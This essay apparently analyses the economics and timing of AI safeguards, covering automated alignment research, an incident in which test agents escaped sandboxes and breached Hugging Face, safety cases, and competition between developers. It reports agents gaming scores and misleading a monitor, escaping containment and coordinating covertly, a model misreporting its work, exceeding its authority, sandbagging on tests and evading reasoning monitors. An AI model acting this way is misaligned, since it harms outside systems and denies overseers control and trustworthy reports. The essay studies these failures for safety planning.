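A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. The researchers combined three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another gives 30 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 50, and if any test shows no improvement, the combined score is zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

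Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

### How fair was the contest with humans?

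Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The humans couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the one that scored highest. Picking the highest score also exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about five points, the highest-scoring one would look about 13 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they don't regard the contest as a direct comparison.

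One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between automated and human researchers look larger than it is. It shows automated researchers closing 85 percent of the gap on deception and humans closing 20 percent, but the 20 percent is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic writes that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human method, which would put the human one between 60 and 70 percent. On three of the seven failures, no human method both passed the ability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the automated researchers took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human method.

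The agents still cost far less per hour than the human researchers. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher was paid $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agent figures exclude the chips used for training and the human work of designing and checking the tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, spent about $22 per agent-hour including computing. At that rate, the same 240 agent-hours would cost about $5,300.

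Human research also contributed to the agents' success. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods they proposed built on one published technique. In a sycophancy trial, leaving out the review of published research lowered the share of the gap closed from 29 to 21 percent, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference, but they could already read published research. If people stopped doing research because agents were cheaper, later agents would have less to build on.

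### From small models to products

The experiment most relevant to commercial developers used a large model. Over about 60 hours, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had been through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released version.

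Sixty hours is short even compared with a six-week half-life. If the result holds up, a developer could fit this kind of work between the end of pretraining and release. But the test covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while Anthropic's usual training must address many more. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers commonly use to make models more capable.

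The earlier project shows that a cheap method may not work in a product. Wen and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the results in April. The agents recovered 97 percent of the performance that the strong model would have gained from correct labels, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had spent a week adjusting existing methods. The search cost about $18,000. When the team tried one of the leading methods with Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by half a point, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it adapted the method badly, but a developer that had postponed its own safety work to wait for this method would have gained little from waiting.

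Automated researchers also need supervision. In the newer study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the tests' format in the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it could share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

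### How fast would prices have to fall?

Suppose a developer expects automated research to make safeguards cheaper. In the earlier worked example, a filter that runs from release prevents harm worth 60 after running costs and costs 15 to set up from scratch. With a six-week half-life, waiting one week loses about 6.5 of that benefit, so the set-up cost would have to fall by about 44 percent in that week to justify the wait. With a one-year half-life, a fall of about 5 percent would be enough.

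Prices might fall that fast once, when a company first automates a task, but they are unlikely to keep falling that fast every week. So a developer with a model already in use should rarely wait for cheaper research. Waiting makes more sense for safeguards on a model that is still a year from release, because nobody is going unprotected in the meantime.

Waiting also makes sense only for failures that people already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first described their work under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title more accurately limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. When the automated researchers had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't generalise, and for a new or very rare failure there may be no test at all. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each experiment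 would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability. A developer that plans to leave safety methods to automated researchers should therefore pay people to build the tests now.

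## When does a safeguard added after release come too late?

The break-even formulas count harm from the day of release and assume that a later safeguard can still prevent some of it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. A safeguard added after release could not have prevented that break-in. Such a safeguard also comes too late if people already have copies of the weights, or if a disaster in the first weeks after release causes irreversible damage.

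### A break-in during testing

To measure how well several of its models could attack software, OpenAI ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and shared their discoveries on an unauthorised message board. Starting on July 10, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own commands on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data.

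The agents were trying to do well on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a study of their behaviour, carried out during six days at OpenAI's offices for METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents used the message board, according to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026). The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the result. OpenAI says this didn't help them, because its version of the program didn't make the check they were trying to pass.

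OpenAI already had protections that would probably have helped, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. In later experiments, the software and standing instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT cut its tendency to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left such protections off to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. A model that refuses to attack anything would get a low score but might still be capable of harm. So a developer that wants an accurate measurement has to limit what the model can reach instead of relying on it to refuse.

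The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

### Containment as a third place to spend

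Containment is whatever keeps a model from affecting the outside world while the developer trains and tests it. It includes sandboxes, restricted networks, monitors and people who can stop a run. It isn't a built-in safeguard, because it leaves the weights alone, and it isn't an added safeguard in the sense used so far, because it has to work before training is over. Let *H* be the expected harm during training and testing, *r* the share of it that containment prevents, and *C* the cost. Then

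net value of containment = *rH* − *C*.

This formula doesn't include the number of customers or the usage half-life, so a model that will lead for six weeks needs as much containment as one that will last two years. So does a research model that will never have a customer. Doubling the number of training runs roughly doubles a company's exposure.

Part of the spending should carry over to later runs, because the same sandboxes and network controls can be reused. Monitoring, however, costs money on every run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing needed to run the monitored models. If running the agents in one training run cost $50 million, monitoring would add about $10 million. By comparison, Anthropic's newest filter for conversations adds less than 1 percent.

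Pauses in training also delay development. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The two pauses add up to 25 days, about half the time between OpenAI's flagship releases in the second half of 2026. Better containment might not have prevented all of that delay, because OpenAI gave Astra's possible hacking ability as a second reason for the first pause.

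OpenAI has since replayed the July incident to test whether its new monitors would have caught the agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

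An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but after testing resumed, the agents soon built another.

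### Safety cases for training runs

A developer could decide what containment a training run needs by writing a safety case before starting it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case for training would have to show that the run is acceptably safe while it is happening.

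On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines of this kind for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts, which are containment, monitoring, and alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding agents for cheating, have models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records that agents can't alter. A live monitor should be able to pause a run before it causes harm.

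OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed the release of models. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own training and other controls once people are using it.

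Such an argument had already failed on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

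The assumption about the internet was wrong. The one about monitoring was right, since the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, as it was expected to, and staff took about two and a half hours after that to stop it by hand. OpenAI abandoned the training of that model. It has since built a system that can stop a research workload from producing more output within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reports.

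So the safety case was useful here mainly because it recorded the company's assumptions, which let the company see which one had failed and which step needed work. But a recorded assumption can still be false, and a developer that judges its own argument may overlook the same gap twice, so outside reviewers can help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

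The cost of each new safety case probably depends on its main argument. Evidence that the model has no way out of the sandbox should mostly carry over to the next run, although a more capable model might find a new way out. But the developer has to collect new evidence for every model if the argument is that this particular model wouldn't try to escape.

### Copies the developer can't reach

Requests to an open-weight model never pass through its developer's servers, so the developer can't force a filter on them. The developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and a business that wants to protect its customers may well install it, but someone planning an attack will leave it out.

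In the earlier example with a six-week half-life, adding a filter after four weeks was worth 35 and building a safeguard in was worth 40. If the operators who install the filter account for only 30 percent of the use and the harm, the filter is worth about 8. If nobody installs it, the developer loses the 3 it spent on setup. The built-in safeguard is still worth 40 as long as nobody trains it away, which is why filtering the training data suits open-weight models better than protections that a little further training can remove.

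Retiring an open-weight model doesn't end the exposure either. Trišović's study of scientific papers covers mostly open-weight models, and its models from 2023 were on average still gaining users at the age when Anthropic retires its recent models.

Companies probably switch models sooner than scientists do, but how long the average user keeps a model matters much less for deliberate misuse. Suppose an unprotected model helps with one attempted attack a month. If the provider adds an effective filter after two months, the model will have helped with two attempts. If people keep using unprotected copies at the same rate for five years, it will have helped with 60.

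Open-weight models can also limit how long a closed model's filter gives protection. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a closed model can help with a particular kind of attack and its provider blocks such requests from release day, an attacker may be able to get the same help from an open model about four months later, unless that model's developer has built in a safeguard that works. Improving the closed model's filter doesn't lengthen those four months.

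A filter added late covers less of the four months after a closed model's release, before an open model catches up. If a new model had no other protection, a nine-week delay, like the one before the first trial of Anthropic's probe-based filter, would leave it unprotected for about half of that time. The filter would still be worth having to reduce harm among the company's own customers. If use halves every six weeks, about 87 percent of a closed model's lifetime use falls within those four months.

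Epoch AI's estimate is for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could take more or less time to appear in open models. If a developer removes hazardous biology from an open model's training data, that model may lag much further behind in biology than in programming. But an attacker needs only one suitable model, so a single developer that skips the filtering can undo much of the benefit of everyone else's filtering.

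*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* gives a theoretical reason to expect the gap to stay small or shrink. In this paper, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare the best models with one trained on a fixed budget. They assume that a model's error in predicting text falls with computing power *C* according to

error = *A* × *C*^(−0.155) + a fixed minimum.

Using ten times as much computing removes about 30 percent of the error above the minimum. Each year, better chips and methods give everyone about 3.9 times as much effective computing for the same money, and the leaders also increase their spending 3.6-fold. With these numbers, the leaders' advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because their error is already small and further spending can remove little more.

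The evidence for the predicted convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues find that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved closer to the best models on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but a comparison by model size is inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the theory applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves. The measured lag is therefore better evidence than the predicted convergence.

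The four months can still have lasting value if other people use them to prepare. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and says defenders will need to prepare for faster and better-coordinated attacks. If a software company fixes a flaw during those months, later models can't exploit it.

### A small chance of a very large loss

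Companies can repair some harm. OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o within days of its faulty update, and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords. But some of OpenAI's agents also copied private data into a public dataset, and deleting the data can't guarantee that nobody kept a copy. The harm from a death or an epidemic is also permanent, and much worse.

Suppose a filter that is ready on release day costs $5 million more than the same filter four weeks later, and that it would prevent 70 percent of disasters. Waiting pays only if the expected loss it allows is below $5 million:

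0.7 × chance of disaster in the first four weeks × size of the loss < $5 million.

| Size of the loss | Waiting is a mistake if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 140 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,400 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 14,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 140,000 |

A developer can't tell from experience whether a risk is this small. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a disaster per release is below 1 in 14,000, it would need about 42,000 similar releases without one. If it released eight models a year and always waited until after release to add the safeguard, it would save $400 million over ten years and run a total risk of about 1 in 175. Most likely nothing would go wrong, and the developer would conclude that waiting had been sensible.

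Irreversible harm also weakens the case for delaying the decision. A developer that installs the filter and later finds that there was no danger has lost $5 million. If it waits and the danger turns out to be real, installing the filter afterward won't undo the harm.

A developer needs some evidence that its model could contribute to a disaster, such as results on tests of the necessary skills. Otherwise, anyone could justify almost any expense by inventing a large enough disaster. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with this by tracking only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a tracked area, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability.

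### Failures that appear only in use

Early spending can't prevent every failure, because developers don't know all the ways a model will fail. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team of testers can reveal a model's full abilities or risks the way the internet will after release. For example, a fault that occurs once in a million requests has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 requests, but it will appear about ten times a week in a product that handles 10 million requests weekly.

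*On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy* quotes the company's argument for releasing models step by step, which is that such releases reveal threats from real use and guide the next generation of safety measures. For example, while using a model internally for long tasks, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. It trained them specifically to remember instructions, turned real incidents into tests, and added a monitor that could pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and those they missed were of low severity.

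Built-in safeguards can also fail in situations unlike those in training. OpenAI acknowledges that models may not carry the values they learned into new settings, including work with other AI systems. In July, some agents refused to join the attack, but others dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents learned to work together. A developer could hardly have written a specific rule against the message board, because nobody expected it.

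Containment has the same limit. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The company then improved its security, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades failed to contain the agents in September. The monitor detected that escape, although nobody had foreseen the route.

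This suggests paying early for protections that don't depend on predicting the exact failure, such as monitoring, a reliable way to stop a run and staff who can respond at night. The developer should keep some money for specific repairs, which it can't design until it has seen the problem. It can also start with a limited release, which reveals faults more slowly but exposes far fewer people to them. In the example above, releasing the model to 1 percent of customers would produce 100,000 requests a week and about a 10 percent chance each week of triggering the one-in-a-million fault.

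Learning from use works best when the early failures are visible and small, as they were with GPT-4o's flattery. It is a poor plan when the first failure could be a catastrophe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the July break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

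## Do competing developers have reason to pay for safeguards in short-lived models?

A developer bears only part of the harm that results from skipping a safeguard, and taking longer to add one may let a rival release first. Competing developers still have good commercial reasons to prevent failures that their customers notice, such as an agent that goes beyond its instructions. They have much less reason to pay for a safeguard when the harm would fall on people who aren't their customers, or when the safeguard would also delay their release by weeks.

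### How a rival's release lowers a model's value

Zhang and Zhang measure the value of a firm's AI by how much a little more capability would add to its future profits. When a rival improves, some customers leave, and for a firm with less than half the market, extra capability is then worth less. Besides the losses from upkeep and frontier growth, a firm that has fallen behind loses further value, so the yearly rate of loss is approximately

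δ = δ₀ + δ₁*g* + δ₂ × gap,

where δ₀ is upkeep, *g* is the frontier's growth rate, and the gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the firm's own. With δ₂ at 0.6, a firm whose leading rival is 22 percent more capable loses an extra 12 percent of its value a year.

Zhang and Zhang set frontier growth at 10 percent a year and upkeep at 8 percent. With four firms and their estimate of how strongly customers respond to capability, δ₁ should be about 2.8, so a leader that stopped improving would lose nearly 30 percent a year before upkeep. But they check their simulation with a δ₁ of 1.5, which gives a loss of 23 percent including upkeep. The simulated rate exceeds 40 percent for firms that fall behind.

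These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Zhang and Zhang say that they chose δ₂ to match how older models such as GPT-3 lost market share, but their account of the calibration doesn't give those shares. They base the 8 percent on writing off chips over five years, which would normally give 20 percent. The simulation also applies the depreciation rule it is meant to confirm, and its results are inconsistent. A firm that stops innovating supposedly loses customers at 23 percent a year, which would reduce a 25 percent market share to about 12 percent after three years, but in the simulation the share falls to almost nothing in that time.

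The theory also describes a firm's whole stock of capability, much of which carries over to its next model. A single model can lose its users far faster, as Vercel's six-week half-life suggests. Suppose a model earns $50 million in its first week and customers pay 2 percent more for a certain safeguard. With a six-week half-life, the safeguard brings in about $8.7 million over the model's life. If a rival's release cuts the half-life to three weeks, the safeguard brings in $4.3 million. A $6 million safeguard would pay for itself in the first case but not the second, unless the developer could reuse it.

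### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* explains where such a premium could come from. In its setup, one provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for travellers.

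The agencies' own data suits their work better, so the provider's data is worth less to them. If the provider has *n* safety examples and an agency adds *k*, the agency's effective total is *k* + *n*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. At a ρ of 0.5, 10,000 examples from the provider are worth 100 of the agency's own, so an agency that wants a total of 150 adds 50. If the provider's data becomes worth 120, the agency adds 30. The provider's extra spending saves the agency money but doesn't make its chatbot safer.

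Competition gives each agency a reason to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take business from the others. With four agencies and moderately similar services, an agency can gain twice as much from lower costs as the industry does. If accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, each agency aims for about 41 percent more data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

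More competitors don't always bring more safety. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to four lowers each agency's target by about an eighth, because each spreads the cost over fewer sales. A short model life similarly lowers the target, by 29 percent if it halves the model's use.

The provider may also spend too little, because it is paid for only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. If it is paid for half, and the agencies still add data of their own, it gathers a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry (again with ρ at 0.5).

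For questions about competition, the main model's weakest assumption is that the provider has no rivals, so it can spend a month on safety without losing customers to another developer. The model also gives no reason to expect spending on preventing catastrophes or harm to strangers.

### When being first pays

The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models competition between two firms that start developing an AI system at the same time and each choose when to release their own. More development makes a system both better and safer, with diminishing returns. The first firm to release gets a larger market share, α, and the harm from an unfinished system falls on other people.

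Let *V*(*t*) be the present value of the whole market to a firm that releases at time *t*. A firm with no rival would wait until *V* is highest, at a time *t*ᴹ. With a rival, the earliest date at which going first is worthwhile is *t**, where

α*V*(*t**) = (1 − α)*V*(*t*ᴹ).

At that date, a large market share with a crude model is worth as much as a small share with a good one. The table applies Qi's example formulas with invented numbers. Quality is 1 − *e*^(−0.25*t*) after *t* months, future income loses 5 percent of its value for each month of delay, and harm has a weight of 1.

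| Situation | Release after | Quality (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| First firm gets 60% of the market | 2.3 months | 0.44 |
| First firm gets 51% of the market | 5.1 months | 0.72 |
| One firm with no rival | 7.2 months | 0.83 |
| Best for society | 8.6 months | 0.88 |

Here, rivalry leads to earlier release more than indifference to harm does. A firm with no rival releases only 1.4 months too early, but even a 51 to 49 split of the market brings release forward by another two months.

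Qi's formula doesn't support the claim that both firms release at the early date. If both did so in the 60 percent case, each would earn about 0.19 in the example's units, but a firm that waited until month 7.2 and accepted the smaller share would earn 0.23. One firm should therefore release early and the other should wait. This is still bad for safety, but one crude model reaches the public instead of two.

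Qi's least realistic assumption is that a firm that releases one day earlier permanently keeps a larger share of the market, however much better the second model is. In practice, the top model changes about every seven weeks and many customers switch, so being first should be worth less than Qi assumes. More development also doesn't always make a model safer, since a more capable model can do more damage.

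### Why the models disagree

The two papers study different kinds of competition. In the first, businesses compete to sell services built on the same model, and safety makes their services cheaper to provide. In the second, developers compete for the same customers, and safety takes time. Qi argues that adding more developers makes the race worse.

A developer can face both pressures at once. It has a reason to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, because the customer would notice and might leave, but it has less reason to stop the same agent from helping someone attack a stranger. It should also prefer safeguards that it can prepare during training, such as a filter, to tests that require the finished model.

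*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the risk of a disaster may not give competing developers a reason to slow down, even if the disaster would be large and would hurt them all. Suppose that winning a race is worth $100 billion, coming second is worth nothing, and the technology carries an expected loss of $200 billion for each competitor, whoever deploys it. Going first is then worth −$100 billion, and letting the rival go first is worth −$200 billion. Going first is better by $100 billion whatever the size of the disaster, so both developers race.

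This result depends on the rival deploying anyway and being equally dangerous. If one developer's restraint leads the other to slow down, or if the more careful developer would win by waiting, the risk no longer cancels out. Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at choices made before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's own argument concerns AI that would give its owner lasting dominance, a much bigger prize than a few weeks' lead on a benchmark. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage and sharing the winner's gains.

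### What a month of testing costs

Suppose a developer expects its new model to lead until a rival's release on a known date. Testing for 30 more days before launch would use up 8 percent of a lead like GPT-4's, which lasted about a year, but 61 percent of a seven-week lead.

A developer that delays a release for testing would lose much less than its total revenue for that period, because it can keep selling its previous model. If it earns $100 million a week and the new model would add $20 million a week while that model leads, 30 days of testing costs about $86 million. The $430 million that the developer still earns during that time is not part of the cost.

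Now suppose a dangerous fault would cost the company $2 billion and other people $6 billion, and the extra testing has an even chance of finding such a fault if it exists. The company expects to gain from testing if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 8.6 percent. If everyone's losses are counted, testing is worthwhile above about 2 percent. Between those two figures, a company that considers only its own profit will release a model that it should have tested for longer.

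A single delay looks even less harmful to a firm in Zhang and Zhang's theory. If the frontier advances by 10 percent a year, a firm that falls one month behind three equal rivals drops from 25 to 24.6 percent of the market. If capability doubles every year, its share drops to 22.4 percent. A firm can probably withstand a one-month delay, but falling another month behind with every model would be a serious problem.

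### Leading a benchmark and earning money

The $20 million in this example could be far too high for some models, because many customers don't buy whichever model scores highest, as OpenRouter's traffic shows. A customer who stays with the same company from one model to the next may hardly notice that the new model came out a month late.

It can also be hard to tell which developer is leading. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put the model 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models were nearly tied on Epoch AI's broader index.

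OpenAI also cut Astra's token prices by 20 percent. A customer choosing between two models with similar scores may care more about price than about which came out first.

Developers nevertheless react strongly to benchmarks. Qi recounts that in December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources from other planned products. If managers overestimate what a lead is worth, they will cut testing time more than their own profits justify.

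### Anthropic's pledge to pause

If every leading developer tested for an extra month, none would lose its place. Qi finds that rivals can keep to such an arrangement when their commitments are public and anyone can detect a breach. Anthropic had made a public commitment of this kind on its own. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, the company promised to pause training or delay release if safety measures fell behind.

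Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can seldom be sure it has a lead when leads last about seven weeks.

Kaplan's argument is strongest for dangers that any leading model would create. If a rival's model will give the same help with a weapon next month, one company's pause delays the danger by only a month. But a pause does protect people whom the company's own model would have harmed, such as the owners of systems that its agents break into during tests.

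Despite the change, Anthropic paused some of its training in August 2026 after its models breached real systems. So the company still accepts some delay, but outsiders can no longer rely on a general promise. In Qi's model, this makes it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to wait.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

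OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that this conflicts with keeping the model within its instructions. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle may try things nobody authorised.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after the planned October date. The company accepted roughly the delay in the example above while competing hard with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

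The decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale only since early September, so OpenAI still had a recent model to sell and gave up only the improvement from 6 to 6.1. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work, so *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* would predict some restraint here. The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI would wait to protect people who aren't its customers.

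### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's published comparisons of GPT-6.2 Astra are mostly with GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released, so they don't directly show which faults in 6.1 it fixed. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, especially when working as an agent. GPT-6 Astra is a reasonable standard, since OpenAI found that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

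The new model seems to report its work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, because it is more likely to leave out known obstacles. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for holding back 6.1. OpenAI may still have improved on 6.1, but a comparison with 6 can't show whether it did.

OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be better at asking permission. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the model may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI's guide also recommends telling the model to check before doing anything destructive or irreversible, so part of the safeguard depends on the customer writing that instruction.

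OpenAI is clearer about the protections around the model. It expanded its monitoring for misbehaviour, strengthened containment during internal training and tests, and limited the version with fewer restrictions on hacking requests to a smaller group of approved users. It also adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, after finding that disguised requests got through more easily. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them. Much of this work can protect later models too, so OpenAI had more reason to pay for it than for a repair that would last only until the next release.

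A longer delay might not have revealed much more. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when researchers were testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi suspects that it recognised some tests of dangerous biology and did worse on them as a result, deliberately or not, although the evidence is indirect. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a developer could spend another month on similar tests, lose most of its lead and learn very little.

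## How do rules treat old and new generations?

Competition gives developers little reason to protect people who aren't their customers, so governments may have to require it. They must then decide whether the rule covers models already on sale. The European Union (EU) gave providers of older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will have withdrawn nearly all of their older models by then. Another problem is that a strict rule for new equipment can keep old equipment in use for longer, as experience with cars and power plants suggests.

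### Why new equipment gets the stricter rule

Vintage-differentiated regulation sets standards according to when equipment went into use, with stricter standards for newer equipment. Lawyers call it grandfathering when existing equipment is fully exempt. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, finds such rules throughout American law, including those on vehicle emissions, drinking water, workplace safety and buildings.

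Legislators have some good reasons to set stricter rules for new plants than for old ones. Designing pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than retrofitting an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules after someone has built a factory. The politics also favour existing owners, who know what a retrofit would cost them and can organise against it, as California's car owners did successfully in the 1960s. Future buyers are harder to organise because they don't yet know who they are. Existing firms may also welcome strict standards for new plants, which make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

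The cost argument is at least as strong for AI, because a developer can't curate the training data of a finished model without pretraining it again. But an exemption is worth less to an AI company than to a power company. An exempt power plant can run for decades, while a leading developer needs a new model within months, and that model has to meet the new rule.

### How a car standard can increase pollution

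A strict standard for new machines makes exempt old ones more valuable. Suppose a machine costs $50,000 and its yearly maintenance starts at zero and rises by $1,000 every year. Suppose also that there is no interest and that competition leaves buyers with no extra profit. The machine then earns $10,000 a year, and its owner scraps it after ten years, when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. If a new standard adds $10,500 to the price of new machines, nobody will buy one until machines earn $11,000 a year. Old machines will then earn $11,000 too, so their owners will keep them for 11 years.

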